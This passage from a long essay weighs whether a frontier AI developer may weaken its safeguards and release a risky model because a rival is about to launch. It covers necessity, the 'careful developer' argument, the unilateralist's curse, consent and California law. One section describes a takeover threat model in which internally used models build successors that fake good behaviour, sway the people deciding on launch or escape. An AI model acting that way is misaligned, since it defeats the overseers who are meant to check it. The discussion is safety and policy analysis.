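Competition is also permanent, while the hiker's emergency ends when the storm does. If the prospect of losing customers to a rival were enough to justify release, A's rule against releasing dangerous models would apply only when A had no competitors, which is when the rule would be easiest to follow.

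A has alternatives too. The customers it is afraid of losing are a few large companies, so it could offer them a discount on its current model, or let their staff use the new one under contract and close monitoring. Either would protect most of the revenue without a public release. If A is short of time because it promised those customers a launch date, it created that part of the emergency itself.

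### Money as a means to safety

A better argument is that A's revenue protects people, because sales pay for safety research and a company with many customers may have more influence on governments and other developers. This argument is also part of the case for keeping careful developers at the frontier. If it is right, losing sales harms the public as well as A's shareholders.

The Code does not rule out counting indirect benefits like these, but A has to count indirect harms as well. Critics of the necessity defence, such as Alan Brudner, ask whether a starving man who steals bread should weigh his life against only the baker's loss, or also against the effect on everyone's respect for the law. If A counts the research that its revenue will pay for next year, it should also count the chance that B copies its release, and what investors learn when a developer sets aside a safety rule because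 of a sales forecast.

Suppose a developer spends 5% of its revenue on safety research. If it cut all its spending in proportion, a $200 million loss in sales would reduce safety funding by $10 million. But it could instead maintain its safety budget and train its next model more slowly, so cutting safety research would be its own choice.

To outweigh the risk, that $10 million would also have to prevent more than 1,000 expected deaths. Some safety research may be that valuable. But if A believes this, it should already be moving money from advertising into safety, where another $10 million might save another thousand people. If a developer says its safety research justifies a dangerous release but spends only 5% of its revenue on that research, it probably doesn't believe its own argument.

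The argument is stronger if waiting would destroy the company, because then there would be no budget to rearrange. It is also stronger if the research needs the company's own most capable models, because then the team couldn't do the same work elsewhere. A would need evidence of both, and losing a few customers wouldn't establish either.

### Four tests for a commercial motive

One test of necessity is whether the developer would still release the model if it had to give up the profit. The developer could actually do this by paying the profit from an early release into a fund it doesn't control. Giving up the profit would also be a suitable penalty if Walzer is right that people with dirty hands should be penalized.

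The test is easy to pass if it only requires that the model make no profit, because A may lose money on every new model for a year and still release it to win customers or raise its share price. So A should give up all revenue above the model's running costs and let customers it gains during the emergency leave without penalty. The test can also be too harsh, because a surgeon who operates only for money still saves the patient. If A fails, outsiders have good reason to distrust its estimates of risk, but the release could still be the lesser evil.

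**Would a narrower release serve the stated purpose?** If A says hospitals need its model to prepare for an epidemic, it can give the model only to hospitals. A general release would need some other reason. This test comes closest to the legal requirement to choose the least harmful alternative. It is probably the most useful of the four because outsiders can check the answer without knowing anyone's motives.

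A developer can make a general release seem necessary by choosing a vague purpose, such as to "bring the benefits of AI to everyone". It should therefore write down the particular harm it wants to prevent before it decides who gets the model. Sometimes a narrow release will leave out people who need the model to prevent that harm. Volunteers maintain a great deal of important software, for example, and the developer may not be able to find and vet them all in time. That would justify adding more volunteers as the developer vets them, starting with those who maintain the most widely used programs.

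An exception based on necessity should end when the threat ends. If B repairs its filters or withdraws its model, A should restore its own safeguards. A developer that is serious about this will set an end date, list the events that would end the exception sooner, and tell its customers about both before they come to depend on the model.

Some releases can't meet this condition, because A can't take back downloaded weights or what a novice has learned. Some threats are also permanent, such as a dangerous model whose weights B has published. A might then need a different rule, but it should argue for one through its normal procedure rather than renew an emergency exception every three months.

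**Could the developer give the same reason at every release?** If so, accepting that reason amounts to a general policy of releasing dangerous models. "Our rivals are close behind" is such a reason, because it will be true at nearly every launch. A developer could very rarely say truthfully, "B's model has been helping attackers break into hospital systems since Tuesday, and ours can repair the flaw."

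A reason can be true even when it is given repeatedly. Firefighters break down doors every week, each time because a particular building is on fire. If careless rivals kept creating real emergencies, A could honestly plead necessity several times a year. It would have to show the particular danger each time, and after the second or third emergency it should ask why its ordinary safeguards never allow for them.

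### Five cases

Suppose developer B releases a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software, with no filters, and developer A has a model that can find and repair the same flaws. The threat to the public is grave and immediate, and A's model could reduce it. This is as close to necessity as a developer is likely to get, but how A releases its model still matters.

| A's choice | Risk from B's model after repairs | Risk added by A's model | Total risk of catastrophe |
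|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 2.0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Give the model to 200 organisations that maintain vital software | 1.2% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| Release it to everyone | 1.1% | 0.6% | 1.7% |

A general release is safer than waiting, but it fails the requirement of the least harmful alternative because the narrow release is safer still. A developer that compared only general release and waiting would wrongly call the general release justified. If A's policy accepts access limits as safeguards, the narrow release may not need an exception. A would have a weaker case in biology. Programmers can repair some software flaws within days, but a new vaccine takes months to test and manufacture, so A's model might add to the danger long before it helped anyone prepare.

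Suppose that A will lose a tenth of its customers by waiting. This fails almost every condition, for the same reasons as the $200 million. Even if those customers switch to B's model, which has worse filters, nearly all of them are harmless, and moving an accountant from one chatbot to another doesn't make an epidemic more likely. The rare customer who wants to make a pathogen is a concern, but A wouldn't stop that person by offering a dangerous model of its own.

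The case is harder if investors tell A that they will withdraw their money if it waits four months, which would force A to close its safety team. The public might then lose something valuable, in addition to any loss of profits for A. A would have to show that losing the team would do more harm than the release, and that it couldn't pay for the team by cutting other work, finding other investors, or moving the researchers to a university or a non-profit. Developers can prepare for this situation. In 2023, for example, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. A company that has no reserves because it spent all its money on computing is partly responsible for its emergency.

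If A accepts this plea once, investors also learn that they can get any model released by threatening the safety team. A should therefore probably refuse, even if giving in would do slightly less harm this time. The plea would be stronger if the company's collapse would give a reckless buyer its weights. But A could delete the weights or arrange in advance for someone trustworthy to hold them. Either would be safer than releasing the model to the public.

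When a government demands deployment, A's defense depends largely on what the government threatens and why. If officials threaten A's directors with prison, the directors may be able to plead duress. A fine or a lost contract is a threat to property, so duress doesn't apply. Either way, A should ask for the order in writing, challenge it if the courts are open, and offer the least dangerous version that would satisfy it. A developer that lobbied for the order can't then claim that the government forced it to deploy.

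The government may instead have evidence of an imminent attack that A's model could help stop, and it may know things about the threat that A doesn't. Release might then be a real necessity, but that would usually justify giving the model to a particular agency, not to the public. Official authority also has limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to that of a debt collector, who has a creditor's authority to recover money but may not torture the debtor, even if nothing else will work.

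Finally, suppose A helped to start the race. It launched early models in a hurry, raised money by promising investors that it would win, and now says that B's recklessness leaves it no choice. Morawetz describes a similar case, in which a driver takes out a car he knows has bad brakes and swerves into a shop window to avoid a pedestrian. The driver was right to swerve but remains liable for the damage. Under New York's rule, a person at fault for the emergency would lose the defence altogether.

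Alexander (2011) sees no real puzzle here. In *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, he judges a person separately at each moment, so someone can be blameless for what he does in an emergency and still be to blame for causing it. This seems right for A. If its release would really save lives, forbidding it because of A's past conduct would punish the people it would save. But A should still answer for its part in starting the race, and it shouldn't profit from the emergency, because that would give developers a reason to create more emergencies.

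A would also have to help end the race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a politician who realizes that her country's war is unjust but can't safely withdraw at once. She may have to continue the war for a while, but only as a way of ending it, and she must also change the policies that led to it. A might release its model on similar terms and use the time to slow its own research and press B to do the same. If A starts training a larger model in the same month to stay ahead of B, it helps create the next emergency.

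## The argument that a careful developer should go ahead

Most developers that want to go ahead can't point to an emergency. They argue instead that a careful company does more good in the race than out of it, so it should keep releasing models even if those models carry some risk. The argument needs five premises:

1. Other developers will soon build systems as dangerous as A's.
2. A careful developer at the frontier lowers the total risk through its research, its example, its influence on policy or the use of its models for defence.
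3. A can do this only by deploying this model.
4. The reduction is larger than the risk that deployment adds, including any risk from making rivals go faster.
5. A's judgement about all of this is trustworthy.

If all five premises are true, releasing the model makes a catastrophe less likely, although A may still have no right to impose the risk on people who never agreed to it. None of the premises is absurd, but the argument works only if all of them are true. If A were 80% sure of each, and they were independent, it should be only 33% sure that all five are true. They aren't independent, since a developer with poor judgement is probably wrong about several at once.

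Karnofsky argued much of this case in a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He is married to Anthropic's president, and he told the interviewer he was not neutral.

### Whether others will soon build it

Karnofsky expects that if everyone who shares his fears about AI stopped working on AI capabilities, progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent. He thinks that if Anthropic alone dropped out, its rivals would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit. He would like AI to move more slowly, but he thinks slowing it this way would do more harm than good.

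This supports the claim that somebody will eventually build dangerous systems. To justify deployment, developer A needs the narrower claim that somebody else will release an equally dangerous model before A can repair its filters. In 2019, some people correctly predicted that others would replicate GPT-2, but OpenAI's caution still delayed public access to such a model by several months.

A's own release could also help make the premise true. Rivals can use the model to automate their own research, or train their models on its answers (distillation), so each release by a leading developer helps others catch up sooner. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 blog post that mostly favours early release, calls this plausibly the biggest downside of releasing a model. A developer can try to stop rivals from using its model in these ways, as Anthropic has begun to do, but nobody has shown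 that this works well against a determined competitor.

In A's case, the premise is probably true of B's coming launch, because B has already trained its model. It is much less certain for the models that B and others will build next year, which A's release might influence.

### What a careful developer contributes

80,000 Hours records three ways Karnofsky thinks a frontier company can lower risk. It can invent safeguards and make them cheap enough for competitors to adopt. It can attract staff by being responsible, so competitors have to become more responsible to keep theirs. It can also tell the world what powerful models do in tests and in real use, which helps even if no competitor changes its behaviour.

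Karnofsky's best example is probably Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters for blocking dangerous requests. Anthropic had to do a lot of work to make them function at all, and more to make them cheap to run. He compares this to solar power, which needed years of subsidised research before it could compete with coal. Once a safeguard is cheap, rivals have little reason not to adopt it. He also observes that policymakers care a lot about whether a safety practice is feasible, so they are more willing to require one that a successful company already follows.

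One objection is that the inventions may not be about safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, spread throughout the industry. Karnofsky acknowledges that some people see it as a commercial innovation that makes models more useful. If they are right, its spread is weak evidence that rivals will copy a safeguard that only costs them money.

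A more serious objection is that a company is careful only as long as it acts carefully. If A releases a model with filters that testers beat in two days, A is behaving like B, and employees at B who argue for better filters can no longer say that A waited. The release therefore damages A's good example, which is one of the benefits that are supposed to justify the release.

The history of Anthropic's filters also poses a problem for the argument. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made them so robust without something like its old safety policy. The work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal. So the best example of what a careful developer can contribute came from a company with a strict rule, while A wants to relax its own.

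Karnofsky replies that most of the pressure came from publicly announcing the goal. Staff knew that missing it would embarrass the company and annoy its leaders, and he thinks this can still motivate them without the threat of a pause. He may be right, but he admits he can't be confident. Anthropic dropped its general duty to pause only in February 2026, so there has been little time to find out.

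A careful company probably does some good by being in the industry for years, but it is much less clear that any one release does good.

### Whether it has to be this model

The premise that A must deploy this model is probably the weakest of the five. Karnofsky's argument is about a company that says "We're out", whereas A would be four months late with one product. In those months A would still sell its current model, employ its safety researchers and talk to governments. It could also study the new model under tight controls and publish what it found. A defender of the release has to explain which benefits A would lose by waiting, and why it couldn't recover them after the delay.

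The defender's best answer is that the frontier moves quickly. Lawfare cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. A developer that stopped improving its models for that long would fall about one doubling behind. Karnofsky thinks a company is much better placed to lower risk if it has the most powerful or most popular models, so a company that kept falling behind would lose its influence.

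A's engineers need four months to repair the filters, but other engineers could go on training the next model. A would lose some sales and attention, but not necessarily its technical position. The argument for going ahead is stronger when the alternative is a long halt in training, or a rule that would delay every model A makes. Even then, A should ask whether a coordinated pause could bring the same benefit. Lawfare suggests that such a pause may be the most valuable safety intervention available to the industry.

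Continuing to train while customers wait also has a drawback, because A would then have a stronger model than anyone outside the company knows about.

### The case against delaying public release

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that this gap between internal and public models can be more dangerous than a public release. The author is mainly worried about an AI taking over, either for its own ends or on behalf of a few people. Suppose a developer uses a model internally for AI research. The model helps build a more capable successor, which helps build another, until one is capable of taking over. That model's goals will depend on the models that built it. A safety check just before the public launch may come too late, because by then the model may be able to fake good behaviour, influence the people deciding about the launch, or escape.

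While a developer delays, governments and the public can't react to abilities they haven't seen, outside researchers can't study the model, and a handful of people have sole use of a very powerful tool. Giving the model to selected partners helps a little, but the author thinks it misses most of the benefits of a wider release, because people learn what a model can do by using it.

The post's main example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic deployed internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released to the public four months later. The author did not think Mythos posed a significant risk of global catastrophe, and tentatively concluded that Anthropic should have released it soon after training. If so, Anthropic's caution did more harm than good, although the author is far from confident about this.

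Misuse is a counterargument to going ahead. The author accepts that delaying the first models that pose a real risk of catastrophic misuse probably lowers that risk in the short term. Over one to five years the effect is less clear, because early release also gives more defenders time to prepare. Over longer periods the author thinks delay is probably bad, since the worst weapons may come from technologies that future AI systems invent, and society will cope better if it has seen AI improve in small steps.

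This gives A little reassurance. Its model could help a novice make a pathogen, and the author thinks delay probably reduces that kind of short-term misuse. The author also notes that defence is probably harder in biology than in hacking, while a model can refuse dangerous biological requests without hurting defenders much. These points give A a reason to spend four months on better filters.

The author recommends against delaying public release "unless you also slow down AI development and internal deployment". A could follow this advice by not using the model for its own AI research until the filters are ready. That would be a bigger sacrifice than withholding it only from customers, and a company that wanted to delay only the public launch should explain why its own staff should still have access. A could also publish its test results and let outside researchers examine the model, so that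 it wasn't kept secret during the four-month delay.

### How small errors change the answer

The fourth premise compares two quantities that nobody can measure well. Some invented numbers show how precise the comparison would have to be. Suppose A's model and its rivals' models are independent dangers, so that:

Total risk = 1 − (1 − A's risk) × (1 − rivals' risk)

If A stops, the total risk is the 20% from its rivals. If A proceeds, its own model adds a 2% risk, but A hopes that its research and example will cut the rivals' risk to 17%.

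| What happens | A's risk | Rivals' risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0% | 20% | 20.0% |
| A proceeds and its influence works as hoped | 2% | 17% | 18.7% |
| A proceeds, but its release also speeds up rivals | 2% | 19% | 20.6% |
| A breaks even | 2% | 18.4% | 20.0% |
| A's influence works, but its model is twice as dangerous as it thought | 4% | 17% | 20.3% |

A has to bring the rivals' risk below 18.4% to do any good. The rivals' risk differs by only 2 percentage points between the hopeful case and the harmful one, and a mistake of that size about A's own model also reverses the answer. No developer can currently tell a 2% chance of catastrophe from a 4% chance, and a forecast of how competitors will respond to a release is likely to be even less precise.

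A defender could correctly reply that uncertainty alone is no reason for A to wait, because A needs only favorable odds, not a precise estimate. If A thinks the rivals' risk is equally likely to fall to 17% or 19%, the total risk averages about 19.6%, which is still lower than if A stops. A breaks even if the chance of the fall to 17% is about 32%.

But the bet assumes that releasing the model would greatly influence other developers. Cutting the rivals' risk from 20% to 17% means removing 15% of the danger from all other developers in the world, and the release would have to remove about 8% just to break even. A company's whole programme of research and lobbying might achieve that over several years, but it would be surprising if releasing one model early did.

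The table also leaves out the option that A's engineers recommended. Suppose A waits four months, loses a little influence, and cuts the rivals' risk only to 17.5%, while its repaired filters reduce its own risk to 0.5%. The total risk is then 17.9%, which is lower than if A goes ahead now and everything works as hoped. These numbers are invented, like the others, and a defender of early release could choose different ones. Still, comparing early release with stopping altogether makes it look better than it should, because A was never planning to leave the industry.

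The formula overstates the harm from A's release in one respect, because B's model would already make some of the same misuse possible.

### Whether A can trust its own judgement

A developer has a financial interest in its own conclusions, and Karnofsky doesn't ask outsiders to ignore it. He told 80,000 Hours that they should judge a company by the whole record of its decisions, or else "just don't trust any AI company". This advice is sensible, but if the public has no particular reason to trust A's judgement, A might be right and still be unable to justify the release to the people it endangers.

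The problem would remain even if every developer were honest and cared only about the public good. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any one member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates, with some error, whether the action would do good. The unilateralist's curse is that such a group acts too often, because the most optimistic member can act alone.

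Suppose five developers can each release a model that would do more harm than good, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the release beneficial. The chance of at least one release is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With N developers and an error rate of p, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If commercial pressure raises each developer's error rate to 20%, the chance rises to 67%.

The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth. Bostrom and colleagues also model members whose estimates equal the true value plus a random error. If the action's harm is about the size of a typical error, a group of only four members has about an even chance of somebody acting.

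Their example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat is uncomfortably close to A's situation. In 1939 Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues and set off the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Rotblat made these mistakes even though he was conscientious and had no product to sell.

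One remedy is for developers to share their evidence, which might reveal that A's optimism depends on a test B has already found faulty. Another is to hold a vote or, if that isn't possible, for each developer to ask how the others would vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium lasted until guidelines were agreed at a conference in February 1975.

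A developer that can't consult anyone can require a larger estimated benefit before it acts. In one version of the model, where real benefits vary about as much as people's errors in estimating them, a member of a group of four should act only if the estimated benefit is at least as large as a typical error. In A's most hopeful case, release lowers the total risk by 1.3 points. If A's estimates are typically wrong by 2 points, and the other assumptions roughly fit, that isn't enough to justify release.

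The 41% figure assumes that the five developers make independent mistakes. In practice they use similar tests and hire from one another, so they will often be wrong together. If their errors were identical, the chance of a harmful release would be only 10%. The curse also matters most when one release is enough to do the harm. If B is certain to launch an equally dangerous model, A's optimism no longer determines whether such a model is released.

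The curse can also favour action. One developer can spoil a joint pause by refusing to take part, just as one permanent member can veto a resolution at the UN Security Council. The developer with the lowest opinion of the pause then decides for everyone. If A and three others wanted to wait and B alone refused, B should ask why its estimate of the pause's value was so different.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support the case against acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries would have stopped them. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. But they reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies often discouraged independent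 action so strongly that a bias towards it did some good.

AI developers don't face much discouragement of that kind. Investors and customers reward them for launching first. Ellsberg also risked prison, whereas A would gain customers, so A's willingness to act alone is much weaker evidence of conviction.

### Karnofsky's case against a rule to pause

When Anthropic removed a commitment from its policy in February 2026, Karnofsky published his personal reasons for supporting the change. He was not defending the release of any particular dangerous model, and he didn't think Anthropic had yet gone ahead with a high-risk system. But his reasons are the best available defence of a developer that refuses to promise it will stop.

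Karnofsky's main reason was that a developer can become unable to show that a model's risk is low long before anyone can prove that the risk is high. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial and other work, he said the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects developers to spend a long time between these two points. A rule that required a pause at the first point would stop a developer when few outsiders would see any reason for alarm.

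This explains convincingly why such a pause might fail to persuade others, but it is less convincing as a reason to go ahead. If nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, it may well be dangerous, and requiring evidence of safety first is a common way to handle that uncertainty. Karnofsky accepts this for the industry as a whole. He told 80,000 Hours that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause and then require a really strong safety case before anyone moved forward. He objects to one company following that rule while others don't, so his argument still depends on what the others would do and how much a lone developer could achieve by continuing.

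Karnofsky's next reason was that a rule to pause distorts a company's judgement. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause and severely damaged its business. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He expected staff to report risks more honestly if a bad result didn't automatically force a pause.

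He is probably right about the reports, but the same observation is a serious problem for the argument that a careful developer should go ahead. If staff at a safety-minded company struggle to judge their own model honestly when the answer could be expensive, they will also struggle to judge whether a release would lower the world's total risk. That question is much harder, and the profitable answer is yes. Removing the rule moves the pressure from the test result to the decision about what to do with it. Another solution is to keep the rule and have people outside the company do the assessment.

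Karnofsky also doubted that a lone pause would warn anyone. In the politics of early 2026, he expected it to make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist", and he expected rivals to use it to raise money and recruit. He thought a unilateral pause could be right in other circumstances, which he described in a private document. He didn't want to commit the company to pausing in those circumstances because he wasn't confident that he could define them well. That is a fair reason to avoid a rigid promise, but outsiders can't use a private document to hold the company to account.

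### Pausing as a warning

Anthropic has tried warning people about AI without stopping its own development. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that on 4 June the company called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow the development of frontier models, because it feared that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight. Its co-founder Jack Clark, speaking to CNN, compared his position to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake. According to Quartz (2026), the company did not call for an immediate unilateral pause.

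Critics found this hard to believe from a company that had not slowed down, since a company that wanted to advertise its models' power might say the same thing. A pause that lost A several large customers would be harder to fake, because a company that privately thought its model was safe would have little reason to accept the loss. On this view, such a pause is the strongest signal a developer can send, and Karnofsky's argument leaves out much of what the pause could achieve. It might embarrass rivals who had said they would stop if others did, strengthen the position of worried employees at other companies, and give legislators a reason to act.

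The response to Mythos gives this view some support. Anthropic held the model back from the public and gave it to selected organisations so they could improve their defences. The head of Germany's federal cybersecurity office then called for a German AI safety institute. But Anthropic could point to a specific danger, Mythos's strong hacking ability, and banks with large security budgets could confirm that this danger mattered. It is hard to know how much of the reaction came from the delay and how much from the evidence.

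A developer that paused without giving evidence for its decision might achieve very little. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid", but gave the public almost no details. Staff and investors revolted, and he was back within days. A developer that announced only that its safeguards were "not yet adequate" could expect similar confusion. Some people would suspect a publicity stunt, and others would assume that its engineers had failed. The company might also get only one chance, because people would take its next warning less seriously if it paused, persuaded nobody and then resumed.

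Karnofsky's pessimism also applied to a particular moment. A company that paused in September 2026 would have looked less eccentric than one that paused in February. A developer should reconsider whether to pause as politics and evidence change, which is hard if it has already decided that pausing alone is pointless.

A is in a better position than a company that is only uneasy about its model, because outside testers got past A's filters in two days. A can let a government agency or an independent laboratory repeat the test without publishing dangerous details. It can announce that it is giving up a launch, estimate the cost, and say what must improve before it releases the model. It can also challenge B to take the same test. B might still launch in three weeks, but it would have to tell its customers whether its filters had lasted longer than two days.

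## Who may decide, and what earlier promises require

Even if A's estimates are right and releasing its model would make a catastrophe less likely, A's directors would still be choosing how much danger billions of people face. Almost none of those people have agreed to let them choose. This objection is about A's right to decide, so more evidence about the filters doesn't answer it.

### Consent to imposed risk

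Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict. Drivers put pedestrians at risk, and nobody could drive if each pedestrian had a veto. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a more workable test in 2003, under which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

Driving roughly passes this test. Most pedestrians also travel by car, the legislatures they elect set the speed limits, and insurers pay people whom drivers injure. A's release does much worse. Many of the people it endangers will never use the model, they had no say in A's rules, and no insurer could compensate the victims of an epidemic.

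A's defenders can reply that if A holds back, the public still faces the risk from B's model, which nobody consented to either. People who must face one risk or the other would presumably prefer the smaller one. Doctors reason like this when they operate on an unconscious patient who would otherwise die.

This is a good reply to the view that waiting is automatically innocent. But a doctor who could wake the patient would have to ask for consent, and A can ask at least some of the public's representatives. B would also be responsible for the risk from B's model, and many people think endangering someone is worse than failing to protect them from somebody else.

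A release can also lower total expected deaths while raising the risk for some people. Suppose B's model is expected to cause 8,000 deaths in countries with good hospitals and 2,000 elsewhere. A's release helps the good hospitals prepare, cutting expected deaths in their countries to 5,000, but it also gives poisoners another tool, raising expected deaths elsewhere to 3,500. The total falls from 10,000 to 8,500, but people in the other countries would have no reason to agree to the release, because their risk has risen by 75%.

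The objection from consent therefore doesn't rule out every release, but it does mean A needs approval from somebody with a better claim to speak for the people it endangers.

### Saunders's principles

William Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, tries to say what a developer in this position owes the public. He worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning. He imagines having joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler from getting the bomb first, and asks which rules would have kept him on the right path even if he was biased or misinformed. He doesn't trust people in a race to calculate which action has the best consequences, so he looks for rules that anyone in a similar situation should adopt:

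1. Seek the broadest and most legitimate authority that circumstances allow.
2. Impose significant risks on others only with overwhelming evidence of a net benefit.
3. Have an exit strategy from the race.
4. Keep accurate intelligence about how close the race is.
5. Weigh the harm of a rival's victory against the risks of racing.
6. Make a serious attempt at the alternatives to racing.
7. Give no power to people or structures that nobody can hold to account.
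8. Notice when you can't uphold your own principles.

Saunders began thinking about these rules when OpenAI was drafting its Preparedness Framework. An early draft didn't say whether the company would release a model it had rated Critical, and a senior executive asked staff, in effect, whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should promise not to release High or Critical models unless it could reduce their risk. OpenAI made that promise but qualified it with its 2025 exception clause.

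Legitimate authority requires, at a minimum, that people without a conflict of interest take part in the decision. Saunders thinks these conflicts come from money and power, but also from effort, because people who have spent years building something and making it safe struggle to think critically about its dangers. A's own safety team would therefore not count as independent. Ideally, legislators, the public and people in other countries would take part too.

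The demand for overwhelming evidence is stricter. Saunders suggests that benefits 1.1 times as large as the costs would not justify a risky decision, but benefits ten times as large might. He also ranks kinds of evidence. Near the bottom is the case where a model has shown a dangerous ability and its developers have patched it only against the behaviour they saw. He calls this "unacceptably perilous" where the risk is catastrophic. A would be in that position if it blocked only the tricks its testers had used.

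One reader objected that a tenfold margin would cripple most honest and responsible developers, though he added that the rule might still be a good one. In the most hopeful version of A's case, A's model adds 2 points of risk and A's influence removes 3 points of its rivals' 20. A tenfold margin would require A's influence to remove all 20. Another reader suggested asking how many people without a conflict of interest had thought carefully about the decision, how varied they were, and how far they agreed. Saunders withdrew the tenfold figure for risks of extinction. He thought a better standard might be a 95% chance that the decision does more good than harm, after allowing for bias.

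Readers also questioned the demand for broad authority. They argued that a company that answers to everyone may follow whatever confused principles the largest audience can agree on, and may respond to public misunderstandings by saying less and less. They thought a small group should examine the company closely, and outsiders should be able to see how that group works. Saunders accepted that his principle was vague and perhaps too idealistic, but he still wanted to know whether a developer was trying to involve more people at all. So far only A's own staff and hired testers have seen the evidence, so A has not tried.

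### Comparing the deciders

Whoever decides whether to deploy the model needs to understand it, have some authority over the people at risk, and be independent of the developer's profits. No candidate is strong on all three.

| Decider | Independence | Knowledge | Authority to decide for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Very low, since waiting costs the company money | High | None |
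| Company board | Low, unless its members have no financial stake | Moderate, and mostly from management | None |
| Trust such as Anthropic's | Moderate | Moderate | None, though its purpose is public |
| Outside reviewers | Depends on who pays and appoints them | High, if they get full access | None, but they can inform those who have it |
| Government agency | High from the company, lower from politicians | Depends on its staff and powers | Whatever the law gives it |
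| Legislature | Fairly high, despite lobbying | Low | The most, but only within its borders |

Stelling and colleagues found that companies' safety policies often leave it unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail.

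A company can also silence the insiders who know most. Saunders recounts that departing OpenAI staff risked losing equity worth millions of dollars unless they signed agreements not to criticise the company. A dissenting member of its Safety Advisory Group could have lost their job and then been pressured to stay silent. After the agreements became public, OpenAI took steps to undo them.

The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold no shares in the company and can elect most of its board, so they are more independent than an ordinary board. But Anthropic chose the first members, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz sees little reason to put much weight on the Trust, given its composition and Anthropic's past actions. Even a perfect trust could only stop the company from betraying its mission, and people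 in Brazil or Kenya did not appoint it to accept risks for them.

An agency can combine expert knowledge with legal authority, but somebody has to create it. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, originally included a Frontier Model Division to advise the state's attorney general. Anthropic successfully argued for removing the division, saying that its mandate was vague and that it might harm smaller companies, depending on its political agenda. Saunders thinks Anthropic should have proposed a better design. If developers help prevent governments from building expertise, they have a weaker excuse for citing that lack of expertise as a reason to decide alone.

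Legislatures are too slow to judge a particular launch, but they can decide in advance how much risk is tolerable. An agency can then apply that rule to each launch, using the developer's evidence and outside tests. Governments already approve medicines in roughly this way. People in other countries would still have no vote under this arrangement.

A has three weeks and no such system. It could still take its evidence to a government testing body, ask directors without shares to vote separately, and invite reviewers it doesn't pay. If the government declines to answer, A can't treat that as permission. California's legislature mainly required transparency, but it also wrote that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

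### Publicity and dangerous secrets

People can't judge a justification they have never heard. Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if making its principle public would defeat the action. A can apply this test to its own reasons for releasing the model. It could tell the public, "We are releasing because more people would die if we waited," if that is true. It would have to hide the reason "We are releasing because customers won't notice how weak the filters are," because customers who heard it would then know about the weak filters.

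Publicity also helps correct mistakes. If A says it is going ahead because B's filters fail, B can produce evidence that it has repaired them. Publicity also lets hospitals prepare, and makes it harder for A to tell regulators that the risk is serious while telling investors that it is negligible.

Some details are dangerous to publish, such as how A's testers got past the filters, because attackers could use the same method. A could partly solve this problem by following the example of undercover police work, where the law that permits it is public but particular operations are secret. It could publish its decision, its reasons, the rough size of the risk and the names of those who approved it, and share the method of attack only with government testers and other trusted experts. It could publish more once it had fixed the flaw.

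Developers can easily abuse this. Saunders says that fear of leaks to an enemy should not always be decisive, and that a developer should be able to describe a specific threat based on active intelligence. He also points out that a developer can ask about hypothetical cases before they arise. A year ago, A could have asked officials, without revealing anything about its model, what a company should do if its filters failed just before a rival's launch.

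Sometimes the danger of disclosure is a reason against releasing the model. If A can't admit how weak its filters are without putting people in danger, it shouldn't rely on those filters.

### What the law allows

California and New York have similar laws for large frontier developers, which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10^26 computing operations. Neither law sets a minimum level of safeguards or mentions lowering them because of a rival.

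AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, shows that a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Whether A may weaken its filters because of B therefore depends mainly on what A wrote in its framework. If the framework has an exception clause and A meets its conditions, A has complied. If the framework requires strong filters without exception, releasing the model with weak ones is a violation, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

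But A can change its framework first. It then has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. With B's launch three weeks away, A could rewrite its rules today, release its model tomorrow, and explain the change after both models were on sale. By the day it released its model, though, A would have to publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the steps it took to follow its framework.

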